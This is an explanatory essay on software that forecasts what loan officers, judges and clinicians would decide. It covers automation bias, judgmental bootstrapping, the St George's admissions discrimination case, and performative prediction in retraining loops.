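# When an AI's Forecast of a Decision Becomes the Decision

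## Forecasting a decision and recommending one

Judges, doctors, loan officers and admissions committees now often have software that assesses the case at hand. Much of it predicts an event, such as a missed payment or a new arrest. Some of it predicts the decision itself. Developers build this second kind from records of past decisions, and it estimates what the same people would decide now. Such a program is a model of the decision-maker, meaning the person or group with the authority to choose. A lender may want one to save time or to keep its branches consistent. But the people whose decisions it predicts also see its predictions. If they follow whatever it predicts, the prediction determines the decision, and anyone who later checks the records will find only that the model was accurate.

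### One loan file, three outputs

In an invented example, a mortgage applicant wants to borrow $240,000 towards a $300,000 house. She drives for a delivery company and keeps the books for two shops, so her income varies from month to month, and debt payments would take 41 percent of it. She has not missed a payment in six years. When a loan officer opens her file, the screen shows one line from an advisory system next to it. The line might read "you would probably approve this", "this borrower will probably repay", or just "approve this".

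"You would probably approve this" is a forecast of a decision, a statement of what the decision-maker will or would choose. A program learns to make such forecasts from decision labels. A label is the answer attached to a past case, which the program learns to reproduce, and a decision label records what someone decided, such as "loan approved" or "loan denied". The forecast is wrong if the loan officer, left alone with the file, would have turned the applicant down. Whether the applicant later stops paying has no bearing on the forecast's accuracy, so a program can accurately predict the decisions of an officer who makes terrible loans.

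The forecast "this borrower will probably repay" is based on outcome labels, which record whether past loans were repaid or went into default, not what the loan officer would have decided. A single default does not prove such a forecast wrong, so the lender has to check the forecasts over many loans. If they are accurate, about 80 of every 100 borrowers given an 80 percent chance of repaying will repay.

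"Approve this" is a recommendation, a statement of what the decision-maker should choose, and it is correct if the choice is a good one. The bank's records don't show whether a choice is good, so someone has to supply a standard. The usual shortcut is to put a cut-off on one of the other two outputs. Suppose the bank earns $12,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $48,000 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, lending is profitable on average when 12,000p is more than 48,000(1 − p), which means p is above 0.8. An applicant at 0.78 gets a "deny". If the bank stood to lose only $36,000, the cut-off would be 0.75, and the same applicant with the same prediction would get an "approve". This standard counts only the bank's money, and it would also need to include the law and the applicant's own interests.

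These differences are easy to miss on the screen. Desktop Underwriter (DU) is the automated underwriting program of Fannie Mae, the American company that buys mortgages from lenders. According to Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU*, the program weighs each factor by the risk it represents and its importance to the recommendation. *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) describes underwriting policies based on how such factors affect loan performance, which is an outcome. But the lender receives a recommendation such as "Approve" or "Refer with Caution", according to *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022).

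Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, arrive at almost the same wording with a model trained on decision labels. They trained a small language model on American mortgage applications from 2024, with the lender's approval or denial as the target. In the main training stage, an answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the lender's decision and 0 otherwise. The finished model matched the lender on 84.5 percent of held-back applications. Lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications, so approving every application would match about 75 percent of a sample with that mix. In the workflow they describe, the officer sees an approve-or-deny recommendation and then makes the final decision. They call a match "decision correctness" and in one place call the targets "outcome labels", although the targets don't record whether anybody repaid.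 By the definitions above, their system produces a forecast worded as a recommendation.

The word "you" in a forecast can mislead. *Decision-Aware Predictive Model Selection for Workforce Allocation*, a 2024 study of underwriters, compared models of each underwriter's own past behaviour with one model of all of them together, and found that the pooled model predicted most individuals better. A lender that adopts the pooled model for its accuracy is in effect telling each officer what the office would do, rather than what that officer would do.

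### How past cases become a prediction

Supervised learning produces both the forecast and the repayment prediction. The developers lay out past cases as rows, each with the facts of one file (income, debts, size of the loan, payment history), written x, and a label y, say 1 for "approved" and 0 for "denied". The program starts as a formula with adjustable numbers. It computes an answer for every row, a loss function measures how far each answer is from the label, and an optimisation routine adjusts the numbers to reduce the average loss. After many rounds, the formula can take an unlabelled file and estimate P(y = 1 | x), the probability of a 1 among files like it. The developers then test it on past cases kept out of training. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, classes this as inductive reasoning,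 which has limits. For example, an insurer that charges a driver more because she owns a red sports car is relying on the accidents of other red sports car owners, even though she may be an excellent driver.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the label means. If we replace the column "approved" with a column "repaid", the same code predicts repayment instead of approval, and the output has a different meaning and different weaknesses.

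A bank learns whether people repay only for the loans it made, so it has no outcome labels for the applicants it refused. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses this "selective labels" problem and a second one, that the recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. Its case is a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The tools in use there predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. Many children in danger are better served by help that keeps the family together, and a model that predicts removals will tend to rank them too low.

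Decision labels also cover refused applicants, and they reflect some of the wider judgement that went into each case, along with the mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts' decisions where the experts appear consistent and from outcomes elsewhere. They concede that experts may be consistent because they share a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

Two studies have measured how far the two targets diverge. *HumanDec* (2026) compared image-recognition models trained on people's choices with models trained on the correct answers. The models trained on people's choices predicted those choices better in 32 of 36 comparisons and did clearly worse in none. The models trained on correct answers were more accurate in 22 comparisons and less accurate in two. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) found a similar result using records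 of human screening decisions. A model trained on those decisions was significantly worse at predicting whether a family later received services than models trained on that outcome, even though it had more information to work with. Neither result is surprising, because a model trained on decisions learns to predict decisions, which is not what a bank needs if it wants to predict repayment.

Outcomes and decisions are harder to separate than the loan file suggests. As the textbook chapter points out, police forces use arrests as a measure of crime, but many crimes lead to no arrest. An arrest may look like an outcome in the data, but it also reflects an officer's decision about whom to arrest.

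### Deference and automation bias

Deference means moving one's decision towards the system's output because the system gave it. The deference weight, w, measures how far the decision moves, from 0 (the person ignores the output) to 1 (the person copies it). If the officer alone would have lent $200,000, the system's figure is $240,000 and the officer lends $230,000, the decision has moved three quarters of the way and w is 0.75. A single yes-or-no decision cannot move part of the way, so for these decisions w is measured over many files, as the share of disagreements in which the officer switches to the system's answer.

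In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) accept that deferring to a system may be rational where it reliably beats people at a task they have no practical way to check. Automation bias means following an automated output when one's own information should have led to a different decision, so someone with no contrary evidence may follow a bad output and be wrong without being biased. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the system anyway.

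Their example of the strong form resembles the invented file. A loan officer thinks, without being confident, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data includes few gig workers but defers to the score anyway, citing the system's good general record. That record seems to count for little when the officer knows why the system is weak on this particular applicant, though it might otherwise be a good reason for an unsure officer to defer. But the diagnosis then depends on what the officer knew at the time, which a loan file seldom shows.

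Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the officer approves because the screen reads "approve", though a payslip in the file contradicts the stated income. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when nobody looks at the payslip because no warning appeared. In its guide, Fannie Mae warns lenders against omission errors. Its Desktop Underwriter system issues "red flag" messages about suspicious data, but the absence of a message does not mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data.

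In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in a flight simulation. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events. Some students had an automated aid that announced the events, while others had only the gauges and a map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students who had it knew that it could fail and that the other instruments were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68. An employer who looked only at the total would correctly see an improvement but would not find out about the new errors.

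Skitka could count those errors because the gauges showed the right answer. A forecast of the officer's own decision can't be checked that way. If the line reads "you would probably approve this" and the officer approves, the forecast matches the choice whether the officer studied the file or barely opened it. To find out whether the forecast was right, the bank needs an unassisted decision, one that the officer makes and records before seeing the output, if they see it at all.

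### What the evidence on deference is about

Most field evidence on deference concerns tools that predict outcomes. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen summarised the findings from American courts on risk assessments, which they define as models that predict the probability of an adverse outcome. Laboratory work has mostly been similar. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the typical experiment as a single exchange in which an AI gives a prediction and the user accepts or overrides it.

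There are arguments both for and against applying these findings to a forecast of a person's own choice. A repayment model gives the officer new information by summarizing thousands of loans the officer never saw. A forecast of the officer's own decision contains at best what the officer would have concluded anyway, so it gives the officer little reason to change their mind. But it does give them a strong reason to stop reading the file early. An officer who departs from the forecast may also feel the need to explain why, since the screen has just presented the predicted choice as normal.

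Direct evidence is scarce. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people. In most of them, participants chose between two payouts after hearing that an AI had already predicted their choice. In the first study, 41 percent of those who heard this gave up a guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 percent of those who heard that a random wheel had set the amounts. Believing that an AI has predicted one's choice can therefore change that choice. But unlike a loan officer who reads a forecast and then decides about a stranger, these participants did not see the prediction before choosing and were deciding about their own money.

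### From past decisions to retraining

In a working institution, all this forms a cycle, the retraining loop. For example, a bank trains a model on its officers' past decisions and shows the output beside new files as advice. The officers defer to it to some degree. The bank records the resulting decisions, and its developers later retrain the model on these newer records. Parts of this loop have existed for decades. Examples include the program that St George's medical school in London used to screen applicants, the graduate admissions system GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin, and Shanghai's 206 system for criminal cases.

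Suppose the officers working alone would disagree with the model on 100 of 1,000 new files. If they see its forecasts first and w is 0.5, they switch to the model's answer on 50 of those. Measured agreement rises from 90 to 95 percent, although the model has not improved. The bank stores these 50 decisions, which the officers would not have made alone, under the officers' names with the other 950. At the next retraining, they count as examples of how the officers judge.

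This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, gives the standard lending example. A model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments cause the default. This happens through the borrower's finances and may take years. A forecast of a decision can change the outcome in less than a minute, because the officer who reads the forecast also makes the decision that becomes the next label.

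## How a model of a decision-maker is built and what it copies

The first model in a retraining loop learns from decisions that people made without it, and people are not consistent. A loan officer who reads the same file on Monday morning and Friday afternoon may give different answers, while a formula fitted to a few hundred of the officer's decisions gives the same answer both times. This consistency is the best argument for building such models. Psychologists made that argument more than fifty years ago, when they found that a formula fitted only to a person's judgements is often more accurate than the person.

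### Judgmental bootstrapping

The method's name, judgmental bootstrapping, comes from the idea that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. An analyst collects a set of cases and records the same few facts about each (psychologists call these facts cues), and a person judges every case. Linear regression then finds the weights b₁ to bₙ in the formula

Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

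that bring Y′ closest to the person's judgements. The Xs are the cues. From then on the analyst computes Y′ for each new case and uses it in place of the person. The method needs only decision labels.

Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, advises analysts to study at least five experts, use more than 100 real cases and keep the number of cues small. Asking the experts which cues they use may not be enough, because an interviewer who thinks she is rating job skills may also be responding to a candidate's height or accent. Armstrong also describes a forerunner of the method from 1917, in which a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, then fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. The formula closely matched the experts' ratings but barely predicted the harvest, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the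 ear.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried the method on a difficult diagnosis, using 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had classed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the actual diagnoses.

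The comparison uses correlations, which run from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), or below 0 if the relation is reversed. An equation known as the lens model breaks a person's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the highest correlation with the diagnoses that any weighted sum of the 11 scores could reach. It was .46, so even the best formula would often be wrong.
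- Rs is the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the formula fitted to them. It averaged .77.
- G is the correlation between the clinician's formula and the best formula. It averaged .68.
- C compares two sets of leftovers, the part of the ratings that the clinician's formula misses and the part of the diagnoses that the best formula misses. It averaged .08. A positive C means that the clinicians noticed something real that no weighted sum of the scores contains.

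The model always follows its own formula, so its Rs is 1 and the second half of the equation is zero. Its accuracy is therefore G × Re, or .68 × .46, which is .31. For the typical clinician, the first half is .68 × .46 × .77, or .24, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .05. The sum is .29, while the measured average was .28. They differ slightly because the terms are rounded averages over 29 people. The clinicians lost about .07 of accuracy by straying from their own formulas and gained back about .05, and the difference is the model's advantage.

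The advantage was small but consistent. The formula outperformed the clinician it modeled in 86 percent of the 29 pairs. When Goldberg built the formulas on only 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they still outperformed the clinicians 79 percent of the time.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient. This composite judge scored .35, better than the typical clinician and the typical model, but fitting a formula to the composite lowered the score to .33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the random error (Rs rose from .77 to .89), so the regression had less noise to remove. It also had more insight to lose, because C had risen to .13. A hospital that can afford several opinions on each patient may therefore gain nothing from modelling them, although few could afford the 29 averaged here.

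The other limit is that a model fitted to a judge's opinions predicts less well than one fitted to actual outcomes. A simple formula that Goldberg had derived earlier, which adds three of the questionnaire scores and subtracts two, reached .44, while the best of the 29 clinicians reached .39. Goldberg proposed modelling the judge only where reliable outcomes are missing, as for a psychologist on a suicide hotline who seldom learns what happened to the callers. Armstrong gives the same advice.

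### How much of the gain comes from the person

Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg about the direction of the effect. In the 11 comparisons Armstrong counted, the models were more accurate than the experts in eight, less accurate in one and tied in two. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found an average gain in correlation of .07. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, with a confidence interval of −.07 to .10 for the experts. An institution that models experienced staff should therefore not expect much improvement. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, the overall estimate rose to .23, but an institution has to work with uncorrected records.

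One of the few disputes over whether models outperform the people they copy came from lending. Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms in a list of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and their models 72 percent. Goldberg then noticed that a few extreme values were distorting the financial ratios. After he rescaled the ratios, 72 percent of the models beat the officers they copied. Dawes, who describes the dispute in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, also reports that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

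Dawes also tested the usual explanation for the gain, that the formula extracts a person's sound policy from their erratic behaviour. If so, the person's weights should do better than random ones. For each of five tasks, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan built 10,000 formulas with random weights that kept only the direction of each cue (higher test scores count in an applicant's favour, for instance). They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true answer.

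| Task | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

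Random weights did about as well as the models of the people, and equal weights did better on every task. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula built from the features they had coded did.

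So a lender that only wants better loan decisions has little reason to copy its officers' weights. It could ask them which facts matter and add those up with equal weights. Copying the officers' weights makes sense if the lender wants to know what they would decide, and the test is then how closely the model matches their decisions. Goldberg's .77 is a result of this kind because it measures agreement with the clinicians, whereas his .31 measures agreement with the diagnoses.

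The practical appeal of such a model is that it saves time. According to Armstrong, Dawes fitted a formula to a psychology department's decisions on 384 applicants to its doctoral program, and the committee had admitted nobody from the lowest 55 percent of the formula's ranking. The committee could have skipped more than half the files and admitted the same people. GRADE, a system at the University of Texas, later saved reviewers time in a similar way.

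### Random error cancels and shared error stays

Suppose a loan officer scores files out of 100 based on payment history, debt and whether the income is irregular, but the scores also vary with how tired or hurried the officer is that day. The officer takes off 10 points for irregular income, although these borrowers repay as often as anyone else. In a regression fitted to 500 files, tiredness and hurry barely affect the weights, because they raise some scores and lower others and so largely cancel out. The 10-point deduction does become a weight, because the officer applies it every time.

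Goldberg quotes a warning about this from Cronbach and Gleser, two specialists in psychological testing. They wrote that using several judges removes their individual quirks, but if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the model will also give it the wrong weight. Armstrong adds that the model will apply the wrong rule more consistently than the people did. He gives the example of academic reviewers, whom experiments have found to be biased against surprising results. A paper with a surprising result has a better chance if the reviewers are unreliable, because one of them may let it through.

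He also reports a case where this may have happened. In the Israeli military, 116 interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on their chances of success, and researchers later checked the ratings against disciplinary offences such as desertion. The interviewers gave higher ratings to conscripts who seemed independent, a trait Armstrong would not expect to prevent such offences. Models of the interviewers did slightly worse than the interviewers themselves, with a correlation of .216 compared with .230.

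A model of yes-or-no decisions can even enlarge a bias. Suppose officers approve 55 percent of salaried applicants with a certain debt and payment history, and 45 percent of applicants with irregular income and otherwise identical files. A well-fitted model estimates the chance of approval at 0.55 and 0.45. If the screen shows only the more likely answer, every salaried applicant gets "you would probably approve this" and every other applicant gets "you would probably deny this". Each forecast is the best available guess about the officer, but a 10-point difference in approval rates has become a 100-point difference in forecasts. Showing the probability instead would avoid this, provided that the officers don't round it to a yes or no themselves.

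### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to decide which applicants the school should interview. He wanted to save work, and the school hoped the program would also remove inconsistencies between the staff who chose applicants. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe the case in *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, it had what the editorial calls a 90–95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

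The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a worse score, whatever their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about 500 applicants a year, roughly a quarter of the total, so 60 equals about one-eighth of the interviews it gave.

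According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected the bias already in the system. Its high match with the panel therefore did not show that it was fair. The match rate would not have exposed the bias either. A fair program would have interviewed perhaps 60 other people in place of 60 who were selected, changing 120, or about 6 percent, of 2,000 decisions. The school had already accepted a gap at least that large between the program and the panel.

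Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the bias by chance in November 1986. He passed an open office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. As Collier recalls, he asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which would have changed the outcome from an interview to a rejection.

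According to Collier, a senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and had seen nothing wrong. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, which criticised the staff because many of them did not know what the program contained.

The program was easier to test than the panel it copied. Collier could run the same applicant through it twice in a minute, changing only the sex and race, whereas panel members would probably notice the repeat. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at the Westminster Medical School, and the editorial raised the question of what was happening in the other schools.

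### What the label records

Franglen's program copied the panel's bias because he tuned it to the panel's decisions. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth showed that a model trained on outcomes can end up with the opposite bias when the records show an outcome only if the decision-maker acts. Police, for example, learn whether a pedestrian is carrying a weapon only by searching. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find anything, and a model trained on the search results will rate that group as a lower risk. The more biased the officers are against the group, the more the model favours it, which they call bias reversal. A model trained on the officers' decisions to search inherits their bias instead.

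The same can happen in lending, where a bank sees repayment only on the loans it made. Suppose loan officers approve salaried applicants they think are 80 percent likely to repay but require 90 percent for applicants with irregular income, and they base these estimates partly on conversations that aren't recorded in the data. Among borrowers with similar files, those with irregular income will then repay more often, because the officers approved only the safest of them. A model trained to predict repayment on these loans will give applicants with irregular income higher scores than similar salaried applicants, while a model trained to predict the officers' approvals will give them lower scores.

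That does not make the repayment model fair or accurate. It will overestimate how likely the applicants with irregular income whom the officers turned away are to repay. The reversal also depends on the bias affecting the choice of whom to approve or search. If prejudice affects the recorded outcome itself, as it can with arrests, a model trained on outcomes may still reproduce it.

Some developers have no record of decisions or outcomes, so they pay people to label examples. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) found that these labels depend heavily on how the question is worded. They asked some people factual questions, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive, and asked others whether the dog broke a housing rule against aggressive dogs. Although the rule depended only on whether the dog looked aggressive, the answers to the factual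 questions implied more violations than people found when they applied the rule, so models trained on the factual labels were harsher.

People who apply a rule seem to allow for doubtful cases in a way that people who only describe a picture do not. So a bank can't reconstruct its officers' decisions by paying someone to mark which incomes look unstable and then applying the lending policy to those marks. It would probably refuse applicants its officers would have approved. A label from a real decision at least records what someone did with both the rule and the applicant in front of them.

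### How well models predict particular people

Early models of judges used a handful of cues, while current ones can process the whole file. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on about fifteen years of US Supreme Court cases, using the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcripts of oral argument. The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse the lower court. It correctly predicted 74 percent of individual votes and 82 percent of case outcomes in the term that began in October 2024, which Stiglitz had kept out of training.

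The Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review, so these figures should be compared with guessing "reverse" every time, which would have got 65 percent of the votes and 73 percent of the cases right. The test had 56 cases, so the model got about 46 right and the constant guess 41. The model identified about seven of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court. As in the lending example, the forecasts gave the common answer too often. A crowd of human forecasters did better than the model on votes (about 80 percent) and worse on cases (76 percent), although the crowd could read the news and wait until just before the decision.

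Accuracy also varied by justice, from 67 percent for Samuel Alito to 86 percent for Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. In one case, the model wrongly predicted that Alito and Clarence Thomas would uphold a man's conviction for making false statements to a federal agency. They voted to reverse, in a decision based on the wording of the law, which covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. Stiglitz suspects that the model had learned the two justices' usual scepticism towards criminal defendants and underrated their commitment to the text. He also warns that a new justice or a change in politics can make old votes a poor guide.

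To predict one person's decisions, an institution must choose between that person's own records, which are few, and everyone's, which are many. Among the underwriters in the 2024 workforce study, the model trained on everyone's records usually predicted better. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found more support for personal models among French appeal judges who decide where children live after their parents separate. French law gives these judges wide discretion. Reusing judges' names to predict their behaviour is a crime in France, so Zambrano replaced each name with a random word before linking it to any rulings.

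He trained separate models for 13 judges with more than 300 rulings each, and one general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. With one type of algorithm, all 13 personal models predicted their own judge better than the general model did. With each of the other two, nine did. These comparisons use the F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the cases with a certain outcome and lower when it raises more false alarms. The best personal model scored 92.85 out of 100, but on only 63 rulings, and these came from even fewer families because each child counts separately.

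The typical advantage was much smaller. On one judge's rulings, that judge's personal model scored 83.5 and the general model scored 81.1. The same personal model scored from 67 to 85 on the other 12 judges' rulings. Zambrano reads such results as proof that the judge's identity matters. To some extent they are, but most of these judges sat in a single city, so a personal model may also be learning about local families or the habits of a local court. The facts of each case also came from the ruling, which the court wrote after deciding. A judge who has decided for the mother may describe the father's home less kindly. A model working from the parents' own papers, before the ruling, might do worse.

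Researchers have since tried to model people with far less data of this kind. A "digital twin" is a language model that is given a large amount of material about one person and answers questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. The model's answers to a long social survey matched theirs about 69 percent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones about 81 percent of the time. Park and colleagues therefore describe the twins as 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

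*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, found weaker results. Across 19 studies, the twins were about 75 percent accurate, but models given only basic facts such as age and sex did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because most people answer many questions similarly, so a typical answer is usually close. The low correlation means the twins mostly failed to capture how people differ from one another. A bank that wants to know what a particular officer would decide therefore needs the correlation as well as the accuracy.

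### Inconsistent people limit the accuracy of any model

Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions twice because a person's own consistency limits how accurately a model can predict their decisions. If a person would approve a file on some days and deny it on others, no forecast can be right every time.

Suppose an officer would approve a certain file nine times out of ten. The best forecast, "approve", will be right 90 percent of the time, but two separate readings of the file will agree only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two approvals plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two denials). A good model can therefore match a person more often than the person matches themselves, because the model always gives the usual answer. For the same reason, dividing a model's accuracy by the person's self-agreement, as Park and colleagues did, can make the model look closer to perfect than it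 is.

To test how consistent the loan officers in his bankruptcy study were, Libby showed them 10 of the 60 firms a second time. Armstrong reports that they gave the same judgement 89 percent of the time. At that rate, the best possible forecast would match about 94 percent of their judgements if they were equally unsure about every firm, but only 89 percent if they were certain about most firms and chose at random on the rest. Some officers saw the repeated firms in the same sitting and may have remembered their first answers, so the real maximum could be lower.

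People's answers to hard moral choices are also unstable. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, in a different order each time. They changed their answers on the controversial pairs roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult or took longer to make it. They were answering a survey, not deciding for real patients, so transplant doctors might be more consistent. But a forecast of people's decisions is least reliable on the choices where they waver, which are also the ones where they are most likely to want advice.

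An institution can also use this kind of ceiling to check its own figures. Suppose a bank's officers repeat their own decisions on 89 percent of files, and a model appears to match them on 97 percent of similar files. No forecast of independent decisions could be that accurate, so the officers have most likely been reading the forecast before they decide.

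## How people respond to a forecast of their own choice

Once officers read a forecast before deciding, the match rate can mislead the bank. How badly depends on whether officers ignore the forecast, copy it, or decide differently because they dislike being predicted.

### The response function

A response function, R, gives the decision that follows each forecast the screen might show. In the earlier example, the officer alone would have lent $200,000 and the system's figure was $240,000. If f is the forecast, u the unassisted decision and w the deference weight, the officer lends

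R(f) = u + w(f − u)

An officer who ignores the forecast has a w of 0 and lends $200,000, so the forecast is $40,000 too high. An officer who copies it has a w of 1 and lends $240,000, so the forecast is right. An officer who resents it might move half as far in the opposite direction and lend $180,000. Their w is −0.5, outside the usual range of 0 to 1, and the forecast is $60,000 too high.

The bank records only the gap between the forecast and the final decision, which is

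f − R(f) = (1 − w)(f − u)

The true error is f − u, the difference between the forecast and what the officer would have lent alone. When w is 0.75, a true error of $40,000 appears in the records as $10,000. When w is 1, the officer copies the forecast, so the recorded error is always zero. A bank could then replace the model with a random number generator and see no drop in measured accuracy, so the match rate contains no information about the officer's judgement or the quality of the loans.

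### Public forecasts that come true

A forecast is a fixed point if people who have seen it do what it predicted, so that R(f) = f. In the formula above, every forecast is a fixed point if w is 1; otherwise, only the unassisted decision is. A yes-or-no decision may have no fixed point. If a defiant officer denies every file marked "you would probably approve this" and approves every file marked "you would probably deny this", no forecast shown to that officer can be right.

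In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied by using a theorem from topology to show that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon applied the same theorem to election polls that year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument. Let P be a published prediction of a price and R(P) the price that results once sellers have heard it. The prediction is correct if R(P) = P. Such a P must exist if R is bounded and is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction makes only a small change in the price.

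Even people who defy forecasts can receive a correct one, provided it is a single probability covering many files. Suppose a bank shows its officers a forecast chance of approval, p, and they approve less often when p is higher. They approve 90 percent of the files marked 0 percent and 40 percent of the files marked 100 percent, and the rate falls in a straight line in between, so the approval rate is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. This rate is above the forecast at the low end and below it at the high end, so an unbroken line between the two must pass through a point where they are equal, which here is 0.6. If the bank shows "60 percent" on these files, the officers approve 60 percent of them.

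Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people believe the forecast, so a correct prediction may exist without anyone finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Continuity can also fail. If a bank sends every file with a forecast below 50 percent to a second officer, the approval rate may jump at 50 percent and skip the value where it would have equaled the forecast.

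*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes two of these obstacles. Its method does not require continuity or advance knowledge of R, because it learns from the responses. Before each forecast, one version of the algorithm checks its past errors on similar files. If outcomes have been above the forecasts across the whole range, it predicts 100 percent, and if they have been below, it predicts 0. Otherwise it searches for a value at which the past errors cancel out. After many cases, its forecasts are right on average, both overall and within each group of files that the developers chose to check. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the error. The proof assumes that R stays the same throughout, which would not hold if officers gradually came to trust the system or tired of it.

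Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass these tests and still be useless. In his example, the outcome rate is always one percentage point above any forecast of 50 percent or less, and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. A system that alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is correct on average because its errors cancel, but its forecasts don't help predict how any particular case will turn out. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent would have an error of only 0.01, because people would follow it 99 times in 100. Yet no other model would score better on the data that the useless forecasts produce, a property called performative stability.

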